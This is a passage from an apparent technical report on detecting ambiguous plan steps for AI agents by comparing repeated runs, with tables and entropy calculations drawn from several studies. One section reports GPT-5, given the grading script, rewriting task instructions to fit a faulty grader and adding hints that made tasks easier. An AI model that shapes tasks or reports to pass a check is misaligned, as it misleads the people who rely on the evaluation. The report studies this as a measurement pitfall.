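An executor's results may also vary because it isn't good enough at the task. Suppose a plan contains the step "Flag every account whose invoices, minus refunds and credit notes, add up to exactly zero". Only one set of accounts is correct, but the executor has to combine several tables to find it, and it may leave out the credit notes in one run and count some refunds twice in another. Ten runs could flag five different sets of accounts, which would make the step look loose.

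Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied how this kind of variation relates to errors. Four models each answered 200 questions from HotpotQA ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs. Each question requires facts from more than one paragraph. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. The texts and tools stayed the same, so changes in the environment can't explain the differences between runs.

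| Model | Average number of distinct action sequences in ten runs | Accuracy on questions with one or two sequences | Accuracy on questions with four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Question difficulty could explain much of this pattern, because a hard question can lead an agent both to try different searches and to get the answer wrong. Mehta measured a question's difficulty by the average accuracy of all four models on it. Among easy questions, the gap in accuracy fell to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. After controlling for difficulty, the number of sequences still correlated moderately with accuracy for Gemini (−0.49) and weakly for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each), while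 the correlation for Claude was about zero.

These figures may somewhat understate the true association. The measure of difficulty includes the accuracy of the model under study, so controlling for difficulty also removes part of the association itself. Mehta still regards difficulty as the main confound.

Disagreement between runs is useful for catching errors. When Claude, GPT-5 or Llama gave the same answer in all three runs, the answer was right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. But disagreement is a poor way to find unclear wording, because runs also disagree on questions meant to have one right answer, such as HotpotQA's and most of those used to test semantic entropy. A team that reviewed every plan step with four or more action sequences would spend much of its time on steps that are clear but difficult.

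An executor can also be consistently wrong. Claude made 61% of its errors on questions where it used at most two action sequences, compared with 25% for Llama.

### The clarified step as a control

The most direct way to find out whether the wording is responsible for the spread is to settle the open choice and run the step again. For the archiving step, suppose a policy file already defines archiving as flagging, so that only the meaning of "inactive" is open. The tester could then proceed as follows:

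1. Write one clarified step for each option, such as "Archive the customer accounts with no login in the past six months" and the same sentence with twelve months.
2. Run the original step and the clarified steps from the same saved state, with the same model, settings, tools and number of runs.
3. Alternate between the versions rather than finishing one batch before starting the next, so that changes in server load affect all of them about equally.
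4. Group all the runs with the same test of sameness, and compare the spread.

If the original step produces several outcome classes and each clarified step produces only one, the open choice caused the spread. If the clarified steps vary as much as the original, the cause is probably an executor that can't do the task reliably, an unstable environment, or another open choice in the step.

Clarifying a step can also make it easier, and then a fall in spread is hard to interpret. For example, "Archive the accounts whose last_login is more than twelve months ago" specifies both the period and the column to use. An executor that used to pick the wrong column in some runs will now vary less, even if it had always used a twelve-month period. The clarification should therefore settle one choice and give no other help.

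Added text can affect an executor for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. To check for this, a tester could include a version with an irrelevant sentence about as long as the clarification, such as "The customer database was set up in 2019". If that sentence changes the results as much as the clarification does, the clarification's effect may not come from settling the choice.

### Separating the reading from the noise

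The comparison can also be expressed in bits, with the entropy used earlier to summarise a batch:

total entropy = information the chosen reading carries about the outcome + entropy left once the reading is fixed

In symbols, H(Y) = I(R;Y) + H(Y|R), where R is the reading and Y is the outcome class. The last term is the average entropy of Y within a reading, weighted by how often each reading occurs.

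Suppose the executor takes "inactive" to mean six months in half of its runs and twelve months in the other half. Under either reading, it flags the accounts that match in 90% of runs, and in the other 10% its query fails and it flags nothing. Over many runs, 45% flag the six-month accounts, 45% flag the twelve-month accounts, and 10% flag none. The entropy of these outcomes is 0.52 + 0.52 + 0.33 = 1.37 bits.

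If the tester fixes the reading, 90% of runs end as intended and 10% end with nothing flagged. The entropy for either reading is 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits. So 0.47 of the original 1.37 bits are noise, and the other 0.90 come from the choice of reading. The choice would account for a full bit if every outcome could be traced to one reading, but a run that flags nothing doesn't show which period the executor chose.

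The result depends on what the errors look like, as the following cases show. In the first three, the step has two equally likely readings, and the executor carries out each one as intended 90% of the time.

| Case | Total entropy | From the reading | Left once the reading is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings lead to the same error | 1.37 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Each reading leads to its own error | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
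| The error under one reading produces the outcome of the other | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| There is only one reading, and half of the runs make the same mistake | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the third and fourth cases, runs of the original step divide evenly between two outcome classes, so their outcomes could not distinguish the two cases, however many runs there were. Runs of the clarified step would distinguish them, because 90% of those runs would agree in the third case, while they would still divide evenly in the fourth.

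The tester also has to decide how to weight the readings. To explain the spread of the original runs, the tester should weight each reading by how often the executor chooses it. If the executor takes "inactive" to mean twelve months every time, the choice of reading adds nothing to the spread, and the first term is zero. Equal weights make more sense for measuring latitude, because the permitted set doesn't depend on which reading the executor usually chooses. With equal weights, the first term would still be 0.90 bits, since the clarified steps give different results for the two periods. But the total would no longer be the entropy of the original runs.

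Small batches make these figures rough. With 20 runs of the original step and 20 of each clarified step, the 0.90-bit estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 bits. That is precise enough to distinguish an open choice like this one from pure noise, but not to rank two steps with values of 0.7 and 0.9 bits.

### Four sources of variation on a desktop computer

The closest published experiment is in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026). It used OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks such as editing a slide or changing a system setting. An agent based on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but about 36% in all ten. To find out why, the researchers changed the decoding, the environment, the instructions and the agents' plans, and reported pass^3, the estimated share of tasks on which three runs all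 succeed.

Three smaller models ran with deterministic decoding, which combined a temperature of zero with a method of calculation that doesn't depend on batch size. This should remove the rounding effect described above. In another condition, the agent also wrote one plan from the instruction and the first screenshot and followed it in every run.

| Model | pass^3 with normal sampling | pass^3 with deterministic decoding | pass^3 with a fixed plan as well |
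|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Two models became more reliable with deterministic decoding and one became less reliable, but none became fully repeatable. If an agent did the same thing in every run, its pass^3 would equal its single-run success rate. With deterministic decoding, the Qwen model had a single-run success rate of 0.293 and a pass^3 of 0.166. The remaining differences between runs may have come from the environment, such as a window that was still loading when the agent took its screenshot. The fixed plan made up for the Qwen model's losses but brought little or no consistent gain over normal sampling.

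Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then varied the desktop environment by changing the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and dock position. They compared three runs on an unchanged desktop with three runs on differing desktops. Pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.454 to 0.416 for GPT-5, and hardly changed for Kimi K2.5. Only the result for Claude was statistically significant. The time zone can affect whether an account's last login counts as more than twelve months ago, if the login was close to the limit, so it can matter for a plan step even though the researchers call all of these changes cosmetic.

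**Clarified instructions.** Next, GPT-5 rewrote the instructions to include details that the original had left out. This raised both measures for all three agents.

| Model | Single-run success, original | Single-run success, clarified | pass^3, original | pass^3, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.454 | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 | 0.555 | 0.357 | 0.382 |

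The rise in pass^3 for Kimi was too small to be statistically significant, although its number of successful runs per task did rise significantly.

Some of the original instructions were ambiguous in the same way as the archiving step. "Make Times New Roman the default Font" can apply to the open document or to all future documents. When a task asked for a "note" on a slide, an agent added a comment, but the grader expected speaker notes.

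However, GPT-5 wrote the clarifications with access to the grading script, and some of them did more than remove ambiguity. One original instruction clearly called for the addresses of five self-service machines, but a faulty script accepted only answers with three. GPT-5 changed the number to three, and the success rate rose from zero out of three to three out of three. Another task was to add the researcher Yann LeCun to a table. GPT-5 added a link to his profile, so the agent no longer had to do a search that had often failed. People reviewed the cases with large changes in success and corrected 25 of the 361 instructions, because 20 had become impossible and five too easy.

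The study also measured success rather than spread. If an agent changed only the open document's font in all three runs before the clarification, and the font for all documents in all three runs after it, pass^3 would rise from zero to one even though the runs were no more alike than before.

The table suggests that many of the original instructions led an agent to the same wrong result each time rather than to different results. The gap between single-run success and pass^3 reflects tasks on which some runs succeeded and others failed. For GPT-5, clarifying the instructions reduced this gap only from 0.122 to 0.105, so most of the gain in pass^3 matches a general rise in success. The gap fell from 0.090 to 0.058 for Claude and grew from 0.151 to 0.173 for Kimi.

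In a related test, a simulated user who knew the grading criteria told the agent what was wrong after each failed attempt, up to five times. Pass^3 rose to 0.632 for GPT-5, 0.706 for Claude and 0.634 for Kimi. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the values were 0.557, 0.668 and 0.496. The specific feedback helped, but it sometimes revealed the solution. In one case, the simulated user named the exact system setting to change and the value the grader expected.

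Finally, the researchers took the clarified instructions and had a model compare successful and failed runs of each task, then write advice and a plan, which the agent followed in its next runs. After two rounds, pass^3 had risen from 0.576 to 0.651 for GPT-5 and from 0.382 to 0.424 for Kimi, but had fallen slightly for Claude, from 0.673 to 0.662.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that variation in strategy is a key cause of unreliability. The results are consistent with this, but these plans also contained information about what had worked, so they could have helped by making the agent more capable. The plans in the first experiment fixed the strategy without such information and did little to improve reliability, though the researchers tested them only on smaller models.

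For plan steps, the study's design is more useful than its scores. A plan step usually has no grading script, so whoever writes the clarification has to find the open choice another way. But the same comparison of original and clarified instructions would have measured latitude fairly well if the researchers had grouped the runs by what each one did to the computer.

### Clarifications, paraphrases and small edits

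The control described above resembles input clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their method compares a language model's answers under several clarifications of the same question, and it depends on the clarifications covering the different readings.

*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that use a language model to rewrite the question. The model has to interpret an ambiguous question before rewriting it, and may settle on one reading. If every rewritten version contains that reading, the answers will agree and the question will look clear. For the archiving step, a model that takes inactivity to mean twelve months might write "Archive accounts unused for a year" and "Archive accounts with no login for 12 months". Comparing these two would make the step seem to have no open choice.

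In one experiment with questions about images, replacing small mechanical edits with a model's paraphrases reduced the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions from 0.708 to 0.637. This supports the criticism as it applies to paraphrases. Clarifications, however, are meant to specify a reading, and the method works as long as those readings differ. A clarification can also introduce a choice that the original did not leave open. If one version is "Archive the inactive accounts of German customers", its results will differ from the others, but no ordinary reader would have understood the original step that way.

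Chen and colleagues propose detecting ambiguity without interpreting the question. Their method makes small edits by fixed rules, replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, expanding a contraction, adding a phrase such as "Hey so", or turning "who" into "which person". The model answers the original question five times and each edited version once. The method then pools all the answers into a single score, which is higher the less they agree. They reason that a clear question should get the same answer after each edit, while an ambiguous one may be read differently. A second version uses the model's internal signals to decide which words to change.

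They tested both versions with three groups of models on two sets of text questions and two sets of questions about images, all labeled to show which questions were ambiguous. Averaged over the four sets, the better version had an AUROC between 0.629 and 0.641, depending on the models, compared with 0.570 to 0.588 for the best method without edits. The edits therefore helped, although the scores remained modest.

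The results for plain resampling matter more for this proposal because they directly test whether repeated sampling detects unclear wording, which it largely failed to do. On the text questions, the semantic entropy of ten repeated answers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones hardly better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.56. It did somewhat better on one of the image sets, with values up to 0.67. The test used models with at most 27 billion parameters and a fairly low temperature of 0.5. The questions in one of the text sets also came with a long Wikipedia passage, which may have steered the models towards one reading. Stronger executors that act with tools could give different results.

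The edits don't separate ambiguity from unreliability either. Chen and colleagues examined their method's errors on 720 image questions with the model Gemma-3-27B. The method detected 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of those 46, 22 were counting questions, where the model's answers probably varied because it couldn't count the objects reliably. Of the 164 ambiguous questions the method missed, 69 had produced at most two distinct answers, because the model sometimes answered about the same object whatever the edit.

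The pooled score does not separate these causes. With only one answer per edited version, a tester can't tell whether the answers differ because of the edits or would have differed anyway. Several answers per version would let the tester compare the variation within each version with the variation between versions. But even a reliable difference between two versions could mean that the model is sensitive to phrasing in general, and that the question is clear to everyone else.

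Mechanical edits are also riskier for plan steps than for questions. If the database has a table called "clients", replacing "customer accounts" with "client accounts" may make the step refer to different data. Adding "please" or changing a contraction is safer, and a tester can use such edits to look for signs of an open choice without thinking of the readings first. To confirm that the choice is real, someone still has to name it and write the clarified steps.

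## Loose steps that every run carries out the same way

An executor may run "Archive the inactive customer accounts" ten times and flag the accounts idle for twelve months every time, although the step could be carried out in twelve different ways. Studies of code generation often find that repeated runs converge like this, even on tasks that researchers made unclear on purpose.

### Why an executor keeps making the same choice

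A low temperature makes collapse more likely. At temperature *T*, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the operation in the archiving step depends on a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives "flag" a probability of 70%, "move" 20% and "export" 10%.

| Temperature | Flag | Move | Export | Chance that ten runs all flag |
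|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 98% |

In a real run, the choice usually depends on many tokens, so the numbers would differ, but a lower temperature generally favours the most likely choice.

Training also creates strong defaults, because some choices are much more common than others in the text a model learns from. If most of the database code it learned from marks old records instead of moving them, the model will probably mark them too, even at temperature 1.

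Developers then usually train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which can narrow its choices further. In a common form of this training, they reward answers that raters like and penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result has a simple formula:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model used to flag accounts in 50% of runs, move them in 30% and export them in 20%. If flagging scores higher than the other two by 3*β*, its weight relative to theirs grows by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability rises to 95%. The raters may have found all three operations acceptable and only slightly preferred flagging. Real training only approximates this formula, but the example shows how a mild preference can make one choice nearly certain.

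Runs sometimes agree because they follow a convention that people share. If a step says "Sort the customers by surname", every run will probably sort from A to Z, and nearly every reader would expect that. A panel of informed people might reject Z to A. If so, the permitted set has only one class, and the lack of spread across runs correctly measures the step's latitude. But the runs would look just as uniform if sorting from A to Z were only the model's habit.

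### Repetition in open-ended writing

Open-ended writing is a useful test of how narrow a model's choices are, because many different answers would be good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per request from each model at temperature 1. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity among a model's 50 responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. With a sampling method meant to increase variety, used at temperature 2, 61.2% of response pairs were still above 0.8.

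However, a similarity of 0.8 doesn't show that two responses contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

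Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label the image in each of 750 responses to "Write a metaphor about time", from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Most of the 36 other images occurred only in responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86. The request permits a practically unlimited number of images, so we can infer almost nothing about its latitude from the spread of the responses.

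The most effective rewordings of the request, such as asking for something other than what most language models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant. A tester could similarly ask an executor to avoid the most obvious way of carrying out a step, and use the results as candidates for a panel to judge. But such runs would no longer show how the executor carries out the original step, and metaphors are very different from database operations.

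### Three coding models on deliberately unclear tasks

Richter and Papadakis tested collapse on programs, whose behaviour a computer can compare directly. In one example, the task description calls for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For a list containing 3, 5, 7.5 and the word "apple", the answer could be 5 (the largest integer), 7.5 (the largest number) or "apple" (the last string in alphabetical order, if only strings count). Every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. Someone looking only at the programs' agreement would have concluded that the description was clear.

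The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three sets of Python problems:

- MBPP, with 378 beginner-level tasks. Other researchers had rewritten each description in three ways: to make it ambiguous, to leave out a requirement, or to make its requirements contradict one another.
- HumanEval, with 164 short functions and one unclear version of each description.
- LiveCodeBench, with 182 competition problems published after 1 January 2025, again with one unclear version of each.

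Each model wrote up to 25 programs per description at temperature 0.8. Richter and Papadakis grouped the programs by their outputs on the benchmark's test inputs.

Unclear wording increased disagreement on average. The chance that two programs gave different outputs on a random test input was 2.79 times as high as with the original descriptions, although the chart covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5. On many tasks, however, all the programs behaved identically. The table gives the percentage of unclear tasks where this happened, first in 10 samples and then in 25.

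| Unclear tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 59.8 → 52.6 | 50.3 → 43.9 | 73.0 → 23.8 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 66.1 → 59.5 | 56.1 → 48.4 | 50.3 → 43.4 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 64.6 → 61.6 | 57.1 → 50.3 | 57.4 → 50.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.6 → 82.3 | 76.2 → 70.1 | 89.6 → 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 → 43.4 | 53.3 → 48.4 | 44.5 → 43.4 |

On MBPP, between 50% and 73% of the unclear tasks showed only one behaviour across ten samples, and between 24% and 62% still did across 25. The HumanEval figures are weaker evidence because its task descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which can settle a choice that the text leaves open. Claude still solved 87.9% of the unclear HumanEval versions at the first attempt.

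Some of these numbers are inconsistent. If the samples are independent and 73% of tasks show a single behaviour across ten samples, at least about 43% should do so across 25, but the table gives 23.8% for Qwen on ambiguous MBPP tasks. Qwen's HumanEval figures have the same problem. For Claude on ambiguous MBPP tasks, the chance that two programs disagree more than doubles between five samples (6.5%) and ten (15.8%), although on average it should hardly depend on the number of samples. The batches may have differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe. The other eight MBPP values at 25 samples lie between 43% and 62%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful 23.8% figure.

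### Benign and detrimental collapse

Richter and Papadakis call a collapse benign if the single behaviour is the one the user intended, and detrimental if it isn't. The collapse on the mixed-list task is detrimental because the tests require an integer. If the user had wanted the largest number, the same collapse would have been benign. The programs would be identical in both cases, so telling the two apart takes outside information, such as a test or an answer from the user.

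On the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks, depending on the model. On the unclear MBPP descriptions, it affected 23% to 55% of tasks, 1.45 to 5.53 times as many as on the originals.

Some of these cases are programming mistakes that a model repeats in every sample, rather than wrong readings. This is probably common on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are hard and making the descriptions unclear hardly changed the rate. The increase on MBPP is better evidence of wrong readings, since only the descriptions changed while the models and tests stayed the same. More attempts at the ambiguous MBPP descriptions helped surprisingly little, raising the share of tasks for which Claude wrote at least one correct program from 44.0% with one attempt to 52.1% with 25. The intended behaviour never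 appeared in 25 attempts for nearly half of the tasks, compared with about 15% on the original descriptions.

Mitsui points out that detrimental collapse is defined against hidden tests, which assume one correct reading, while whoever wrote a plan step may accept several. If every run flags accounts after twelve months, the database owner may be satisfied, but the step also permits moving them after six months. Benign and detrimental collapse cause the same error in measuring latitude, although the difference matters to the people affected by the result.

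### The effect of temperature and sample size

A tester can make collapse less frequent by drawing more samples or raising the temperature. Richter and Papadakis measured how each change affects detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini, apparently with the original descriptions.

| Setting | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 samples, temperature 0.8 | 19.6% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
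| 25 samples, temperature 0.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 10 samples, temperature 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

Going from five samples to ten helped much more than going from ten to 25. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced detrimental collapse on all three benchmarks without requiring more samples, but never eliminated it. For a plan step, a fairly high temperature seems sensible when looking for alternative readings, and the executor's ordinary temperature when predicting what it will do.

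Measured detrimental collapse also depends on the choice of test inputs. Richter and Papadakis ran a separate comparison with Claude, replacing the benchmark's inputs with 1,000 generated ones per task. Detrimental collapse rose by 3% to 14% on most of the unclear task sets, because the generated inputs missed some of the differences between programs. It fell by about half on LiveCodeBench.

### Clarifying questions that depend on disagreement

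Several systems use disagreement to decide when to ask the user a question. ClarifyGPT, for example, samples several programs for a description and asks about any differences in their behaviour. Richter and Papadakis simulated such dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini as the programmer and another language model, which was given the intended behaviour, as the user. After each answer, the programmer received an updated description and wrote a new batch of programs. The dialogue ended when all programs in a batch behaved the same way.

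| Unclear tasks | Solved without questions | Solved after the dialogue | Detrimental collapse before any question | After one question | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% | 76.5% | 86.2% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
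| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 48.4% | 73.6% |

The dialogues solved more tasks in every set, but detrimental collapse also grew in every set. Both can happen because a dialogue ends only when the programs agree, so every unsolved task ends in detrimental collapse. The last column is therefore 100% minus the share of solved tasks. Much of the growth follows from this stopping rule and doesn't mean that the questions turned correct programs into wrong ones.

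The column for results before any question is asked matters more for measuring latitude. On 11% to 50% of tasks, depending on the set, the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour from the start, so the user was never asked one.

Even when the user is asked a question, it can be about the wrong choice. Richter and Papadakis explain that the questions depend on how the model's own programs differ, which may be only in rare cases. In the mixed-list task, some programs might return nothing for an empty list while others raise an error. Once the user settled what happens with an empty list, the programs would agree, and the user would never be asked to choose between integers and all numbers. If the archiving runs differ only in whether they flag or move the accounts, a question based on them won't be about the idle period. A real user might notice the gap and bring it up unasked, which the simulation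 doesn't test.

### Newer models and agents that act

The study is limited as evidence about plan steps. The researchers added the defects to the descriptions deliberately, and real plans may leave different things open. The tasks are mostly small, self-contained Python functions. Newer models have since replaced the three tested, and their outputs may be spread differently across runs. The tested models' training data may have included MBPP and HumanEval, although collapse also occurred on the more recent LiveCodeBench problems.

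No one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Mitsui used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 but assumed collapse and didn't measure it again. He also warns that collapse may be specific to code, because in the VeriMed study, repeated translations of safety requirements into logic disagreed for some requirements.

Evidence on agents that act is less direct. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models try to fix 50 real software bugs, five times each, at temperature 0.5. Llama 4 Maverick submitted a fix in all five runs and failed the tests every time on 33 tasks, GPT-5 on 19, Claude 4.5 Sonnet on seven and Gemini 3.1 Pro on four. Mehta concludes that the agents repeated the same misreading of the bug report. Asking them to state their understanding before editing barely changed the share of successful runs, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0%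 for GPT-5.

The agent clearly failed repeatedly, but it is less certain that it interpreted the bug report the same way each time. For GPT-5, the text of the five failed fixes overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated bugs. As with the metaphors, this comparison is too easy to pass, because even different fixes for one bug will usually change the same file and use the same variable names. Fixes with an overlap of 0.27 can still be quite different. The tests may also reject a fix that the bug report's wording permits.

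The requests in Ong and Vikati's *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (2026) are more like loose plan steps. They gave Claude Code requests such as "add user authentication" and "how do i deploy this?" in four software projects and recorded which product it chose. Three models ran each request three times from a clean copy of the project, for a total of 2,430 responses. For automated testing and release, the agent chose GitHub Actions in 152 of the 162 responses with an identifiable choice, and for payments it chose Stripe in 64 of 70. Other requests had no such default. For real-time updates, the most common choice was custom code, which accounted for only 21%. In 136 responses (5.6%), the agent asked a question without making an identifiable choice.

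These counts combine models, projects and five phrasings of each request, so they don't measure the spread of any single step. That makes the agreement on GitHub Actions more striking, because it hardly changed with phrasing or model. However, Claude Code itself extracted the choices from the responses, and Amplifying, which published the study, sells similar benchmarks to makers of software tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents' defaults matter.

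### Is a shared default harmless?

One could argue that collapse is not a problem. If an executor always interprets "inactive" to mean twelve months without activity, the user gets a predictable result, and the wording is clear enough in practice. People also rely on unstated defaults whenever they give instructions, and spelling everything out has drawbacks.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, provide some support for this. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in more than 98% of its outputs. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. Stating every requirement wasn't a good solution either, because the models followed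 requirements less well when a prompt stated more of them.

Someone who approves a plan for immediate execution may need to know only what this executor will do, and a batch of runs that all come out the same is good evidence of that. The behavior still has to be acceptable. If all ten runs export and delete customer records, the step is predictable, but the approver needs to see one of those runs before agreeing to it. Identical runs of one model can't establish whether the wording is "clear in practice", because that depends on how people understand it.

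The default may also change while the plan stays the same. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance with an unstated requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. More recent agents show larger changes. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the earlier requests with newer models. Asked to add caching (storing results for quick reuse), Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while the newer Claude Fable 5 did so in 57% of identifiable choices, which a team that had seen only the older model's runs would not have expected.

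Context can change a default just as easily. Ong and Vikati report that Claude Code always chose the hosting service Vercel to deploy the JavaScript projects, but chose Railway for the Python project in 82% of cases. This may be sensible, since different projects suit different services. Mitsui describes a less obvious case, a function that calculates octagonal numbers with the formula *n*(3*n* − 2). One rule in the prompt required the function to preserve the type of number it received. With that rule alone, functions written by Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 returned 29.75 for an input of 3.5. After Mitsui added eleven other rules, including one to reject invalid input, both models' functions treated 3.5 as invalid and rejected it. A plan's author could cause a similar change in a step by adding a general safety rule elsewhere in the plan.

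### Why disagreement counts for more than agreement

If two runs differ by more than noise and both comply with the step's wording, the step permits more than one outcome. Agreement across runs is much weaker evidence that a step is tight, because many loose steps also produce it.

Suppose half of a plan's steps are loose, and 60% of the loose steps collapse to one outcome class in ten runs, about the middle of the range for the unclear MBPP tasks. Suppose also that there is no noise, so tight steps always produce one outcome class. Out of 100 steps, 50 tight and 30 loose ones will then show complete agreement. Ten identical runs therefore reduce the probability that a step is loose only from 50% to 30/80, or 37.5%. With 25 runs and a collapse rate of 50%, it falls to 25/75, or about 33%.

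These results depend on the collapse rate for plan steps, which is unknown. If only 10% of loose steps collapsed, ten identical runs would lower the probability that the step is loose to 9%, which would be fairly good evidence of tight wording. If 90% collapsed, the probability would still be 47%, and the approver would have learned almost nothing from the runs.

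## Comparing runs across different agents

A second agent may have a different default from the first, so it can reveal a choice that the first always makes the same way. Suppose the first agent, the deployed executor, flags the inactive accounts in every run, while a second agent built on another model moves them to an archive table in 80% of its runs. A hundred more runs of the first agent would not reveal this alternative, but one run of the second has an 80% chance of revealing it, and two runs have a 96% chance.

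Changing an agent's model probably affects its runs more than changing the framework around the model. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that automates office support work. The average number of changes it made per run ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 across models, but only from 0.4 to 0.7 across agent frameworks. They call this evidence preliminary, and some of their comparisons rest on small samples or single runs.

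### Spread within agents and between them

If several agents carry out a step equally often, the entropy of all their runs together has two parts:

pooled entropy = average entropy within agents + divergence between agents

In symbols, H(Y) = H(Y|A) + I(A;Y), where A is the agent and Y is the outcome class. This is the same identity that separated the choice of reading from the noise, with the agent in place of the reading. The divergence, I(A;Y), measures how much knowing the agent helps predict a run's outcome. It is zero if all agents behave alike, and it can't exceed 1 bit for two agents or 2 bits for four.

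| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Pooled entropy | Average within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags | Always moves | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Flags in half of its runs, moves in half | The same | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Flags in 80%, moves in 20% | Flags in 20%, moves in 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |

In the first row, each agent has a spread of 0 bits, so a tester who used only one of them would think the step left little latitude. The pooled entropy is 1 bit in every row, so it can't distinguish two agents that consistently make different choices from two agents that each vary from run to run.

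Most published studies report how often pairs of runs agree, not entropy. Agents can then be compared by measuring how often runs from different agents agree against how often runs from the same agent agree, averaged across the agents. In the third row, two runs of the same agent match 68% of the time and two runs of different agents match 32% of the time. Over many runs, two agents can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on average, and the two rates are equal only if the agents have the same distribution of outcomes.

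Small batches make agents look more different than they are. If two agents both choose evenly among the same five classes, ten runs of each will show a divergence of about 0.18 bits on average. A tester can check for this by shuffling the agents' names among the runs many times and recalculating the divergence each time. If the original divergence isn't clearly higher than the shuffled ones, the agents may well have the same habits.

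The divergence also depends on which agents are in the pool. If one agent always moves the accounts and three always flag them, the divergence is 0.81 bits. With one agent of each kind, it is 1 bit, although the agents show the same two classes in both cases.

### Clear and ambiguous programming tasks

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, compared disagreement within and between models on a benchmark called Orchid. It contains 1,304 programming tasks and 5,216 ambiguous descriptions of them, one for each of four types of ambiguity per task:

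- **Lexical:** a word has several meanings. A "pattern" in a text could be a literal string or a search expression with wildcards.
- **Syntactic:** the grammar allows several readings. In "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it", "it" could be the sorted list or the original one.
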